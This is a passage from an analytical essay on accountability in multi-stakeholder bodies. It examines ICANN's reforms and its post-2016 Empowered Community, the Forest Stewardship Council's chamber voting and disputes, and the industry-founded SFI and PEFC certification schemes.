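Palfrey also warned that people might remember ICANN as a case of organisational self-destruction. Instead, ICANN grew larger and more important, but it could do so without being popular because it alone controls the root.

### Participation in place of accountability

Mueller offered a different explanation. People can hold an organisation to account by voting out its leaders, leaving for a competitor, or appealing to an outside authority that can overrule it. They can also voice their opinions, but this has no guaranteed effect unless they can also do one of the other three. Mueller argued that ICANN gave people a great deal of opportunity to voice their opinions but very little to do the rest. Participation made ICANN look legitimate without limiting what its board could do, so the board used it as a substitute for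 accountability, though not necessarily on purpose.

The argument rests on three reforms. The first replaced the user elections with the At-Large Advisory Committee, which has 15 members. Regional federations of user organisations choose ten, and the nominating committee chooses five. At the time, individuals could not join the federations, and ICANN had accredited only 82 organisations in six years. At least half of these were chapters of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet. The advisory committee in turn appointed five members of the nominating committee. ICANN paid for the advisory committee's travel and staff support, which Mueller estimated at $1 million to $2 million a year. Mueller compared the advisory committee to a company union, which the employer sets up and manages.

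In the second case, ICANN commissioned researchers at the London School of Economics to review the council that makes policy for domain endings such as .com. They reported in 2006 that three business groups with overlapping interests each had their own votes on the council. Together these groups had nine of the 27 votes, and noncommercial users had three. ICANN's board agreed to give noncommercial users six seats. Business groups objected, and in July 2009 the board let the noncommercial group elect only three of the six and filled the other three itself. Two of the board's appointees had strong ties to business or trademark interests.

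Mueller's third case was the Affirmation of Commitments of 30 September 2009. It replaced the agreement under which the Commerce Department had supervised ICANN, and many people welcomed it because one government's control over a global body was hard to defend. The Affirmation instead set up regular reviews of ICANN's accountability, its security, its effect on competition, and its public directory of domain name owners. The head of the governments' advisory committee and ICANN's chair or president would pick the reviewers, largely from ICANN's existing groups. The board had to act on the reviewers' recommendations within six months but did not have to accept them.

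The first case supports Mueller most clearly, because users lost votes and got an advisory committee instead. The second looks less one-sided over a longer period. Incumbents delayed the shift in power, but from 2011 the noncommercial group elected all six of its council members. The advisory committee also gained some influence, because from 2010 users' organisations chose one voting director.

The third case left out much of the US government's power. The Commerce Department still held a separate contract for the IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. These involve keeping records of who runs each domain ending, which blocks of numerical addresses each region has, and which code numbers internet software uses. The department checked every change to the root zone before it took effect. It could also give the work to someone else, which gave it leverage that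 no review team had. In March 2012 it rejected ICANN's bid to renew the contract, saying that no bidder had met its requirements, and it awarded ICANN the contract only in July, after a second round of bidding.

Mueller called for a way to recall directors and a stronger independent review process. ICANN adopted both seven years later, when its contract with the US government was about to end.

### The end of the American contract

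In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the extent of US surveillance of the internet. That October the heads of ICANN and several technical organisations met in Montevideo and called for faster progress towards ending American control of the IANA functions. On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up this control if ICANN's community could design a replacement. The department would not accept a plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge.

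One group worked out who would run the functions. ICANN created an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, to run them under contracts. The address registries and the engineers who write internet standards could move their part of the work elsewhere if they were dissatisfied, and a review could recommend moving the domain name work too.

A second group, with members from across ICANN, considered what would restrain the board once the department's oversight ended. In August 2015 it proposed making the community ICANN's sole legal member, with the rights under California law that the bylaws had denied to voters in 2000. The board objected that such broad powers could destabilise ICANN. The group settled for a "sole designator", which has the legal right to appoint and remove directors but fewer other powers than a member. The board had limited its future overseer, though much less than it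 had in 2002.

The board conceded so much this time because the community's representatives could hold up the whole transfer by withholding their support. In 2015 only the US government could give ICANN the transfer it wanted, and the government wanted a plan with broad community support. In 2002 nobody who mattered to ICANN had made its reform depend on elected directors.

Senator Ted Cruz opposed the transition, arguing that it would give authoritarian governments power over the internet, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas asked a federal court to block it. The judge refused, and the contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016. The new bylaws took effect the next day, and ICANN and the department formally ended the Affirmation of Commitments in January 2017.

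### How the Empowered Community can stop the board

The designator is called the Empowered Community. It is a legal association with five members, each of them a group within ICANN:

- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional registries that hand out numerical addresses
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for registries such as those of .uk and .de
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for the registries and registrars of other endings and for business and noncommercial users
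- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments

Two technical committees, on security and on the root servers, advise ICANN but have no say in the Empowered Community. Ordinary users don't belong to it directly.

Suppose the board approves a budget that cuts the money for a service many of these groups want. To reject it, they would follow these steps:

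1. Anyone can ask one of the five groups to oppose the budget. The group has 21 days from ICANN's notice to accept the petition.
2. That group has another seven days to find at least one other group to support it.
3. ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days, where the board and its critics can argue their case.
4. The groups then have 21 days to support the rejection, object to it or abstain. The budget fails if at least four support the rejection and no more than one objects.
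5. A caretaker budget keeps ICANN running while the board writes a new one.

The whole process takes up to 70 days. Other powers follow a similar course but need different majorities.

| Power | Groups that must support it | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or a strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 | 1 |
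| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | 3 | 1 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |

A group that chose a director can remove that director on its own if three-quarters of its decision-makers agree. If the board ignores any of these decisions, the Empowered Community can seek mediation and then go to an independent review panel, whose rulings are now binding. It can also ask a California court to enforce its rights. Governments cannot vote on a challenge to a board decision based on their formal advice, which prevents them from using a vote to defend their own influence.

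These powers count as real restructuring by the standard used here because people outside the board can remove it, but they are hard to use. Governments decide by consensus in their committee and will often have to abstain. The other four groups must then all agree before they can reject a budget or recall the board. Registries and noncommercial users, who disagree about many things, must also reach a common position within a single group. The community can reject a budget but cannot write one.

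The Empowered Community first acted in 2017, when it approved a change to a fundamental bylaw proposed by the board itself. By the end of 2025, it had not rejected a budget or recalled the board. That could mean that the board takes more care because these powers exist, that participants are broadly content (467 of them were asked about this directly in a survey), or that the thresholds for using the powers are too high. The voting record can't show which explanation is right. No dispute had led the groups to vote the board down, so the most important part of the 2016 design remained untested.

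### Who stopped the sale of .org

The closest thing to a test was a dispute over .org, the domain ending that most charities use. In 2002 ICANN had given .org to the Internet Society, which set up a nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry to run it. By 2019 .org had more than ten million registered names.

In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed a cap that had limited price increases to 10 per cent a year. Nearly all of the more than 3,000 people and organisations that had commented on the plan opposed it. ICANN's staff went ahead without a board vote, as one would have expected from Palfrey's study of earlier comments.

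In November the Internet Society announced it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, was advising the firm. Charities feared higher prices and pressure to suspend the domain names of groups that offended governments or companies. Hundreds of nonprofits joined a campaign against the sale, and several members of the US Congress wrote to ICANN. Ethos offered to limit price rises for some years and to set up a council to protect free speech, but critics doubted the council would be independent.

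The registry's contract with ICANN required ICANN's approval for the change of control. The Empowered Community had no vote, because its powers cover budgets, bylaws and directors, not decisions about individual contracts. Its members could have threatened to remove directors, but that would have been a drastic response to one sale.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more direct leverage because his office supervises the state's nonprofits, including ICANN. His office began asking for documents in January 2020, and on 15 April it sent a letter urging ICANN to reject the sale. ICANN's board, which had put off its decision more than once, refused consent on 30 April. It objected that a nonprofit would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt and uncertain duties to the people who used .org. Becerra had raised many of these concerns in his letter.

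The order of events doesn't prove that Becerra changed the board's mind. The board had been asking Ethos hard questions for months, and the public campaign may have been enough. But ICANN's contract restrained the Internet Society, and Becerra, a state official, put the strongest formal pressure on ICANN. The Empowered Community, which ICANN had created to replace government oversight, played no formal part. Even after the federal contract ended, ICANN was still answerable to public authorities in California, where it was incorporated.

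Namecheap, a large registrar, used the independent review process to challenge the removal of the price caps. In December 2022 a panel ruled that ICANN had broken its own bylaws, chiefly because it had not made the decision openly enough. The panel told ICANN to reconsider the question but did not restore the caps, so nothing changed immediately for Namecheap's customers.

This was still more than an outsider could expect when Mueller was writing. Only one company had used the review process by then, over its application for the .xxx ending, and it said the case had cost it $5 million. The company won in 2010, and although the ruling was only advisory, the board approved .xxx the following year despite governments' objections. Even so, a process this expensive is mainly useful to companies. ICANN also promised a standing panel of trained reviewers in its 2016 bylaws, but it had still not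 seated one seven years later.

### The reviews that replaced supervision

The 2016 bylaws required ICANN to carry out the reviews it had promised in the Affirmation of Commitments. The reviews proved hard to keep up. Volunteers spent years on long reports, and ICANN was slow to carry out the recommendations. In 2020 the third review of accountability and transparency proposed dropping or suspending some of the other reviews and adding a "holistic" review of how all ICANN's parts worked together. The board accepted the idea, subject to a pilot, and postponed several scheduled reviews.

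The fourth accountability review was due in 2024, but the board postponed it too. In 2025 representatives of ICANN's groups began a "review of reviews" to decide which ones were worth keeping and how to run them. They had good reason to do this, because the volunteers were tired and many recommendations overlapped. But ICANN had offered these reviews in 2009 in exchange for the Commerce Department ending its supervision, and the department can no longer object if they lapse. The reviews are part of the bylaws, so only ICANN's own groups, an independent panel or a court can now hold the board to them.

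## The Forest Stewardship Council and its voting chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council's members outrank its board, whereas ICANN's board decided how much power everyone else would get. The members have argued since the founding about how to divide the votes among themselves, and the hardest question has been how many to give companies. A timber label exists to change what companies do, but it also needs them because they manage the forests and sell the wood.

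### From two chambers to three

At the founding meeting in Toronto in 1993, some environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, did not want companies to vote at all. The meeting settled on two chambers, one for social, environmental and Indigenous groups with 75 per cent of the votes, and one for businesses with 25 per cent. If united, the first chamber could reach a two-thirds majority without any company's vote.

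The founding members endorsed the statutes in September 1994. FSC admitted in an early paper that people had read the statutes differently, which had caused misunderstandings about who was supposed to do what.

In 1996 the members split the first chamber in two and gave the environmental, social and economic chambers a third of the votes each. Companies' share rose from 25 to 33.3 per cent, which fits Black's view that bodies give way to the groups they depend on. The chambers' shares have not changed since. The FSC has answered every later crisis by changing its forestry rules or its administration.

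### How a motion passes

FSC's current statutes, the *Estatutos* (2026), split each chamber into a Northern and a Southern half with equal weight, so each of the six "sub-chambers" holds a sixth of the total vote. The board decides which countries count as Northern, using classifications such as the World Bank's.

Individual members together can hold at most 10 per cent of their sub-chamber's vote. In a sub-chamber with 50 organisations and 100 individuals, each organisation would have 1.8 per cent of the vote and each individual 0.1 per cent, so one organisation would have as much voting weight as 18 individuals.

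The economic chamber is open to timber companies, shops, consultants, trade associations and certification bodies, so auditors can vote on the rules they are paid to apply. Certification bodies and trade associations cannot sit on the board, which has four directors from each chamber.

For a motion to pass, according to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, it has to meet three conditions:

- Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part.
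- More than half of the votes in each chamber are in favour.
- At least two-thirds of all votes are in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first condition but not towards the other two.

Suppose campaigners propose a ban on logging in a certain type of forest. For simplicity, assume that only organisations vote, 600 in all.

| Sub-chamber | Votes cast | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
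| Environmental North | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Environmental South | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Social North | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Social South | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Economic North | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Economic South | 100 | 55 | 55% |

By a simple count, 406 of the 600 organisations, or 68 per cent, support the ban. Because the six sub-chambers have equal weight, the official result is the average of the last column, 75.8 per cent, which is well over two-thirds. But support in the economic chamber is the average of 40 and 55 per cent, or 47.5 per cent, so the motion fails.

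The motion would pass if eleven Northern companies changed their votes, or six Southern ones. A Southern company's vote counts twice as much here because half as many Southern companies as Northern ones voted.

Narrow majorities in all three chambers aren't enough either, because a motion needs two-thirds support overall. If the economic chamber supports it by the barest majority, support in the other two has to average about 75 per cent.

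The FSC describes this system as consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition, but it could equally be described as giving each of the three chambers a veto. The vetoes protect whoever prefers the existing rules, whether companies resisting a stricter standard or campaigners resisting a weaker one. They also protect the chambers themselves, because any change to the voting system needs a majority in all three.

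### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The FSC's first serious crisis was about enforcement. In *Trading in Credibility* (2002), the Rainforest Foundation, a campaign group, argued that the FSC could not rely on its certifiers. A forest company chooses and pays its own certifier, so a certifier that fails too many clients will lose business to a more lenient competitor. Using case studies from countries including Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland and Thailand, the foundation accused certifiers of approving operations that plainly broke the FSC's principles, and the FSC of failing to discipline them.

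The FSC had been accrediting certifiers itself, deciding which ones could issue its certificates. It was also trying to increase the amount of certified forest, which gave it a reason to be lenient with certifiers. In 2006 it moved accreditation to a new company, Accreditation Services International (ASI).

The separation dealt with only part of the complaint. The FSC owned ASI, and companies went on paying their own auditors. ASI also had only three managers in 2008 to oversee the certifiers that had issued 8,000 FSC certificates. By 2011 there were more than 22,000 certificates, and ASI still had three managers.

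Members were still trying to fix the problem in 2025. One motion that year concerned auditors' expertise and accountability, and another sought more FSC control over the independent bodies it had created. Neither is on FSC's list of motions that passed. Members approved a plan for a digital system to track volumes of certified wood, which should make false claims harder to make.

### Plantations

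The FSC adopted a separate principle for timber plantations in 1996. Critics such as the World Rainforest Movement thought the FSC should not certify plantations at all. They argued that a eucalyptus plantation is a crop, not a forest, that large plantations had taken land and water from local people, and that shoppers who saw the FSC's tree logo would imagine something other than a plantation.

In 2002, FSC members asked for a review of plantation certification. A working group drawn from all three chambers recommended in 2006 that the FSC keep certifying plantations but hold them to the same principles as other forests. Members approved a revised set of principles along those lines in 2012. The critics did not get their main demand, which was to exclude plantations from certification.

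By then some supporters had lost patience. In October 2008 the campaign groups Greenpeace, FERN and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation published *Regaining credibility and rebuilding support*, a joint statement with the Tropical Forest Trust, the logging company Precious Woods and an association of African timber firms. Responsible companies had reason to sign, because the label they had worked for would be worth little to them if anyone could get it. FERN gave up its membership in June 2011.

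### Intact forests and Greenpeace's departure

The environmental chamber's biggest victory came at the 2014 general assembly in Seville. Greenpeace proposed Motion 65, on "intact forest landscapes", which are areas of at least 50,000 hectares with no roads, settlements or other obvious signs of industry. The motion required the FSC to protect the vast majority of such forest inside certified areas. If a country had not written its own rules in time, a default rule would put 80 per cent of the intact forest in each certified area off limits.

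The motion won the majority it needed in the economic chamber, which showed that campaigners could use the chambers to pass a measure that would cost companies money. But members had voted for a goal, and deciding how to apply it took years of further argument, especially in the Congo Basin, where much of the forest open to loggers was intact.

Greenpeace International left the FSC in March 2018. It said the FSC worked unevenly and had not proved a reliable way to protect forests in high-risk regions such as the Congo Basin. Several of Greenpeace's national offices stayed.

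When a member leaves, its chamber keeps a third of the vote, and the remaining members' votes count for more. Greenpeace's departure therefore did not reduce environmental groups' formal power. But their chamber lost one of its most demanding members, and the FSC lost a famous name that had made the label believable. Hallström and Boström had warned of this weakness, which giving the chambers equal votes does not fix.

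In October 2025 members replaced the fixed thresholds by passing Motion 45, which allows logging in intact forests under conditions. The biologist Joeri Zwerts, an individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed it. According to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, each landscape gets guidelines that Indigenous peoples and local communities help to write. Companies must monitor wildlife in a way that allows comparison between regions, and must act if the results are bad. The university described the previous position as a ban on harvesting under the FSC label, although the default rule had left up to a fifth of the intact forest open to logging.

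Zwerts argued that governments had already set these areas aside for logging, and that if an FSC-certified company could not work there, an uncertified or illegal one would. He also said that the dispute had held back the FSC's growth for ten years and even threatened its existence. Without the motion, he said, the FSC would quickly have lost all relevance in the Amazon.

Motion 45 passed by what the university called an overwhelming majority. It must have won more than half of the vote in the environmental chamber, so companies did not force it through. Zwerts had spent six months discussing the text with Indigenous peoples, unions, governments and conservation groups, which is the kind of learning between opponents that Bernstein and Cashore hoped for. But part of the argument for the motion was that companies would otherwise do without the FSC, and it is unclear from the vote how many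 members supported it out of fear of losing the companies rather than because they had changed their minds about forests.

### A new date for converted forest

The FSC also relaxed its rule on land where natural forest had been cleared. Under the old rule, plantations that had replaced natural forest after November 1994 generally could not be certified. The rule was meant to stop companies from clearing a forest and then selling the replacement as green. Many members in the South thought it unfair because European countries had cleared much of their forest centuries earlier and could certify what they planted afterwards, while countries that developed later could not.

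In October 2022, at an assembly in Bali, FSC members moved the cut-off for forest clearance to the end of 2020. This allowed companies that had cleared forest between the old and new cut-offs to apply for certification, provided they repaired the damage. The change took effect in July 2023, together with a set of rules called the Remedy Framework, which also applies to companies that the FSC expelled and that want to return. According to Preferred by Nature, a certifier, the framework requires a study of the original harm, talks with the people affected, and verified restoration or compensation.

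Large pulp and paper companies gained a way back to the label, and communities gained a claim to compensation. The old rule had excluded the companies but given communities no such claim. Whether this was a good bargain depends on whether the companies pay. According to Preferred by Nature, some 5,000 people in Sumatra and Kalimantan were still waiting at the time of the 2025 assembly. A motion to tighten oversight of the framework does not appear on FSC's list of passed motions.

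### Did equal votes mean equal power?

The best-known argument that they did not comes from *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, by Moog, Spicer and Boehm (2015). They traced the FSC's first two decades through documents, observation at campaigners' meetings in 2003 and 2004, and consultation with people from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They chose the FSC because many people held it up as a model. If companies could dominate even the FSC, more loosely designed schemes would probably do worse.

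One approach to the FSC draws on Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who argued that dominant groups keep power largely by winning consent, often by making real concessions. On this view, companies can keep their power without controlling the FSC's votes. They can give campaigners a fair hearing and agree to reasonably strict rules, as long as those rules don't threaten how the industry makes money.

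Moog and colleagues accepted that the chambers had worked for writing standards, but concluded that the FSC had failed to transform commercial forestry or slow the loss of tropical forest. They blamed market forces and the gap in resources between companies and NGOs, neither of which a voting system can change.

Shops wanted more certified wood than the early members could supply, and companies that disliked the FSC's terms could turn to rival labels founded by industry. The FSC responded by letting manufacturers mix certified wood with "controlled wood", which only has to avoid the worst sources, such as illegal logging. Each new type of certificate gave campaigners more to check, and a small NGO may have only one person covering the whole subject. Olson's problem of unequal stakes could therefore recur even though the FSC had equalised the votes.

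NGOs can then keep their influence over the rules only by staying in the FSC, where their names help to sell wood they may have doubts about. Moog and colleagues expected some NGOs to leave and the FSC's legitimacy to suffer as a result. Greenpeace International left three years later.

Defenders of the FSC can answer that stopping tropical deforestation is an unreasonable test, because farming causes most of it and a timber label has no influence over cattle ranchers. They can argue that it is fairer to compare certified logging with uncertified logging, and research by Zwerts in Gabon and the Republic of Congo gives them some evidence that certification benefits large mammals such as gorillas and elephants. They can also point to Motion 65, which passed while the article was awaiting print publication, even though companies had strong commercial reasons to oppose it.

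These answers are good on output legitimacy but weaker on who holds power. Motion 65 shows that campaigners could win a vote, but the next eleven years look more like what Moog and colleagues described. The strict rule was applied slowly, the group that had proposed it left, and supporters defended its replacement partly as necessary for the FSC's survival. If Motion 45 turns out to protect forests better than the 80 per cent rule did, both sides may be right.

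### The Mapuche conflict in Chile

Moog and colleagues focused mostly on groups that had votes but found them less useful than they had hoped. In southern Chile, the FSC's rules affected the Indigenous Mapuche, who had long been trying to recover land that companies had planted with pine and eucalyptus. No chamber could grant their main demand, the return of this land. Chile's two largest forestry companies obtained FSC certificates for their plantations in 2012 and 2013.

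Maher, Pedemonte-Rojas and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Role of Multistakeholder Initiatives in the Radicalization of Resistance* that certification made the conflict worse. They used interviews, documents, the FSC's own records and satellite data. The FSC's principles require companies to respect Indigenous rights, and its process invites communities to take part, so certification raised hopes about land. But the FSC can only grant or withdraw a certificate, not transfer land. Disappointment, together with the companies' conduct and state repression, helped to radicalise the protest movement, and the violence that followed left everyone worse off.

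The conflict was much older than the certificates, and it is hard to tell from a single case how violent it would have become without them. Maher and colleagues also put some of the blame on the companies and the state. Even so, the finding suggests that consultation can do harm, because a body that invites people to discuss a grievance it has no power to settle may leave them angrier than if it had never asked.

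### The Indigenous chamber and the 2025 assembly

Indigenous organisations can join any of the three chambers, depending on whether their main purpose is social, environmental or commercial. They are therefore spread across all three and do not hold a majority in any of them. FSC Canada has a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, and some members have wanted the international body to do the same.

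In 2011 members agreed to create a Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee, which advises the board. A motion for a fourth chamber came before the 2017 assembly in Vancouver. Rehnström (2017) reports that Bradley Young of Canada's National Aboriginal Forestry Association and Adam Mwarabu, who is Maasai, supported it in a debate there. An audience member asked what would happen to non-Indigenous people who live in forests, and Young agreed that the question needed an answer. Speakers at the same session presented plans for a new Indigenous secretariat in Panama, with its own board and some FSC funding. Only the secretariat went ahead, an outcome Mahoney and Thelen would call layering.

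Supporters tried again at the assembly in Panama City in October 2025, which over 700 people attended. The FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists Motion 05 as "Establish a Fourth Indigenous Chamber". Motion 01 would have adjusted the voting percentages of individual and organisational members. The FSC shows the full texts of the motions only to members.

Neither motion is among the 16 that FSC reported as passed. Its report lists only the motions that passed and gives no vote counts, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a chamber rejected the two or their proposers withdrew them. The number of motions voted on is also uncertain, because FSC gives it as 36 in one version of the report and 42 in another.

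Lack of time is an unlikely explanation. Under FSC's published rules for the assembly, members deal first with motions that change the statutes, and both of these motions would have changed them. The rules also banned new motions during the week, but FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed a single exception, for a motion to create the Indigenous chamber. The original text was probably no longer fit for a vote, and somebody still hoped to hold one that week.

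The proposal for an Indigenous chamber struggled, and even members who sympathised with it could have voted against it for several reasons. If four chambers had equal shares, each existing chamber's share of the vote would fall from 33.3 to 25 per cent, and all three had to approve the change. A fourth chamber with a veto would also make every later motion harder to pass, and someone would have to decide who counts as Indigenous.

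The assembly approved a motion to make certification easier for Indigenous communities, and Motion 03, on how to assign new members to the three chambers. The statutes now require the board to write a protocol for these assignments. Its criteria must include whether applicants support the FSC's mission, know the chamber's field and will contribute to its work. Hallström and Boström expected voting systems like this one to shift disputes towards membership categories, and Motion 03 looks like an example.

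The statutes the FSC published in February 2026 still have three chambers and still limit individuals to 10 per cent of each sub-chamber. The Indigenous committee has continued with other business. Davis-Angeles's *Reflections from the Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee Meeting 52 in Istanbul* describes discussions of intact forests, peoples living in isolation, and the revision of the FSC's principles. The committee also discussed Indigenous self-identification, a question that would have to be settled before any fourth chamber could be created.

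Supporters of the chamber will have to submit a new motion. FSC's *Motions 2025* (2025) states that motions the assembly did not consider will go no further, and that a motion needs seconders from both chambers other than the proposer's. FSC must hold its next assembly by October 2028, although the board can organise an electronic vote sooner.

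## Forest certificates founded by industry

Industry founded the FSC's main rivals, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in North America and PEFC, which began in Europe. Companies began with complete control of SFI and now have a third of the seats on its board, whereas the FSC gave companies more of the vote over time. The FSC and SFI now look alike on paper, but environmental groups have argued for years that the likeness is superficial.

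### A code for the trade association's members

The American Forest & Paper Association's board approved the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in October 1994. The association's members held about 90 per cent of the industrial timberland in the United States. Its slides, *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), give the main purpose as improving the health and growth of privately owned forests. A secondary purpose was "to improve the public policy climate for practicing forestry". Companies presumably hoped that their own code would make stricter laws less likely.

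In 1996 the association made SFI a condition of membership. It expelled 15 companies that year, and ten more resigned, citing SFI as a reason. The association accepted the loss of 25 of its roughly 200 members, so the code had some force. But companies reported on their own forests, and critics were attacking the scheme for having no independent certification, according to BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996).

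The association brought in outsiders gradually. An External Review Panel, with members from conservation groups, universities and government, checked whether the annual report presented the companies' data fairly. By 1999 the panel had begun to worry about the data themselves. It helped set up a project in which two foresters carried out more than 50 field reviews over three years, after which the panel vouched for the companies' reports. This account comes from *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program* by Neil Sampson, who was on the panel by 2006.

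In 1998 the association introduced voluntary audits. A company could have its own staff, a customer or an independent firm check its compliance. The association also opened SFI to non-members, who paid a fee based on their sales. By early 2000 companies had completed or promised outside audits for 20 million acres, about a third of the land in the programme. The association's board still made the decisions, and the industry supplied the money.

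### How SFI left its founder

The next change followed pressure from buyers. In 1999 Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, committed to buying FSC-certified wood. The association wanted SFI to become the recognised American standard, but its market research showed that running the scheme in-house was hurting its credibility.

In 2000 the association therefore created a Sustainable Forestry Board with 15 members. WOODWEB's *Forest management* reported that 60 per cent of them came from outside interest groups, which would have left six seats for industry. Sampson described a board in 2001 with five seats for conservation and environmental groups, five for professional and academic experts, and five for forest companies. Sampson did not record who chose the members, which matters because the association could have chosen mild critics if it made the appointments itself.

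The board became a legally separate organisation in January 2002. One of its first decisions required companies to plan for the protection of known sites with critically imperilled species. According to SFI's *Annual Progress 2007*, the board had authority over the standard, certification procedures and complaints from 2002, but became the sole governing body of the whole programme only in 2007, so the trade association remained involved in running the rest until then.

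In July 2006 the two boards agreed on a complete separation, and on 1 January 2007 a new charity, SFI Inc., took over. The existing board stayed on and took charge of everything. Fernholz, Howe and Bowyer (2007) wrote in *Forest Certification Update* that critics had complained of industry control since 1994, and that the separation would let SFI begin to distance itself from that reputation. Licence fees from organisations that use its certificates made up about 65 per cent of SFI's revenue in 2025, according to SFI (2025). Other sources included government grants, conference fees and sales of educational materials.

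Mahoney and Thelen would call most of this layering. The review panel, the optional audits and the standards board each left the trade association in place, but together they allowed the scheme to run without the association.

It is hard to tell how much the final separation helped SFI gain acceptance. The programme covered 57.5 million acres in January 2000 and had 135 million certified acres by the start of 2007, so most of the growth came while the association was still involved. During 2007 the number of chain-of-custody certifications rose from 21 to 102. These certifications are a better sign of demand than acreage, because they cover firms that handle and sell the wood. But SFI had issued new chain-of-custody rules only the year before and had just gained PEFC's endorsement, so independence was one of several changes that might explain the rise.

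### PEFC and its national schemes

National groups of forest owners founded PEFC in 1999 as the Pan European Forest Certification scheme. Families own much of Europe's forest, often in small plots, and many of them thought the FSC suited large estates better and gave too much say to people who owned no forest.

PEFC is an umbrella body that endorses national standards. A national body writes its own standard and submits it, an independent assessor compares it with PEFC's requirements, and PEFC's members vote on whether to endorse it. SFI won endorsement through this process in December 2005. One condition, as Fernholz and colleagues explained, was that SFI set up an accreditation programme for its auditors, which made SFI's own checks more formal. In return, SFI-certified forest companies could license PEFC's forest management logo without another audit.

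PEFC grew quickly. It dropped "European" from its name in 2003 and took in the Canadian industry's scheme as well as SFI. By early 2007 it had endorsed 22 programmes covering 196 million hectares. Its members elected two North Americans to the board that year, according to an SFI newsletter (2007).

PEFC later admitted international stakeholder organisations, such as trade unions and industry federations, as voting members alongside the national bodies. Its general assembly elects the board, which is supposed to reflect the main interests and regions that support PEFC, but no group is guaranteed a third of the seats. The national bodies also pay membership fees, ultimately funded by forest owners and wood companies. Opening up membership has not persuaded PEFC's strongest critics to join, including Greenpeace and WWF, the best-known environmental groups in this field.

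### The dispute over SFI's independence

In 2009 the campaign group ForestEthics filed two complaints, asking the US Internal Revenue Service to investigate SFI's charitable status and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against SFI's marketing. Dead Tree Edition's *Great Forest Certification War* (2009) printed extracts from both letters.

The tax complaint argued that SFI served the timber industry and not the public. As a precedent, The Tyee (2010) described a charity that American steel fabricators had set up to certify fabrication plants. The US Tax Court agreed with the tax authorities that the charity operated for the industry's private benefit and did not qualify for exemption. SFI, however, kept its charitable status.

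ForestEthics also attacked SFI's audit results. According to Printing Impressions' *ForestEthics Report Says SFI Label is 'Green Marketing Scam'*, the group examined 543 audits since 2004 and found none that acknowledged a major problem with issues such as soil erosion, clearcutting or water quality. In one case, two auditors had spent five days assessing an area larger than Pennsylvania. Companies might prepare well for audits, but that seems unlikely to explain all 543 results. The FSC had faced similar complaints about auditors being chosen and paid by the companies they audit, so this weakness is not limited to programs founded by industry.

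SFI answered partly with an open letter signed by all six of its environmental directors, who objected to the campaign and pointed to their lifelong work in conservation. It also sent ForestEthics a cease-and-desist letter in April 2013. ForestEthics filed another complaint with the FTC that spring. ForestEthics (2013) counted 24 companies that had moved away from SFI since 2009, including Hewlett Packard and Office Depot.

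Regulators have not upheld the charge. SFI (2022) stated that the FTC investigated, found no violation and took no enforcement action. Even if this is accurate, the FTC's decision not to act against a label's advertising does not establish that the label's board is independent.

A similar case is open in Canada. In late 2022 the legal charity Ecojustice complained to the Competition Bureau on behalf of eight environmental groups, and the bureau opened an inquiry. The groups want SFI to stop calling its certification "sustainable", publish a correction and pay a $10 million fine. They argue that the standard often requires a company to have a programme that "addresses" a problem, such as endangered species, without requiring the programme to work. SFI replied that its standards do include outcomes, that accredited outside firms decide who gets a certificate, and that industry holds only a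 third of its board seats. The inquiry had produced no result by April 2026, according to Corporate Knights' *Canada's biggest sustainable forest label has a clear-cutting problem*.

SFI's board now has 18 seats, and in July 2026 its website named 16 directors: five environmental, five economic and six social. The chair ran the Arbor Day Foundation, a tree-planting charity. The vice-chair and the secretary-treasurer came from forest companies. The environmental directors included the heads of two professional bodies, one for foresters and one for people who look after trees in towns. The social directors included a trade union official, a state forester and two people from Indigenous organisations.

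Given these numbers, companies cannot outvote the other directors, so the charge that they control SFI has to rest on its funding or on how those directors get their seats.

The funding argument is weaker than the argument about how directors are selected, because the FSC also gets most of its income from the companies it certifies. The FSC's members elect its directors and can change its rules by passing a motion. SFI has no comparable assembly of members, and its governance page describes the three sectors without explaining who chooses their directors. An environmental group that dislikes SFI's rules can comment on a draft but has no vote of its own against the board.

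Better evidence would be a rule that companies fought and the board adopted anyway. The closest thing is SFI's statement to Corporate Knights that companies gave up 19 certificates between January 2022 and June 2024 because they could not meet new requirements. This suggests that the rules exclude some companies, but it doesn't show that the industry's directors had opposed them.

### How competition changed both sides

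*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) studies British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden, where the FSC competed for legitimacy with schemes sponsored by industry or landowners. Environmental groups supported the FSC, but it needed to cover more forest. Its rivals already had the forest but needed someone outside the industry to endorse them.

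Lawson and Cashore found in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* that SFI had tightened many of its once-flexible rules and shared some of its authority, while the FSC had made some of its principles more acceptable to industry. SFI's changes seemed to have won it credibility with some conservation groups and leading retailers that had originally supported only the FSC.

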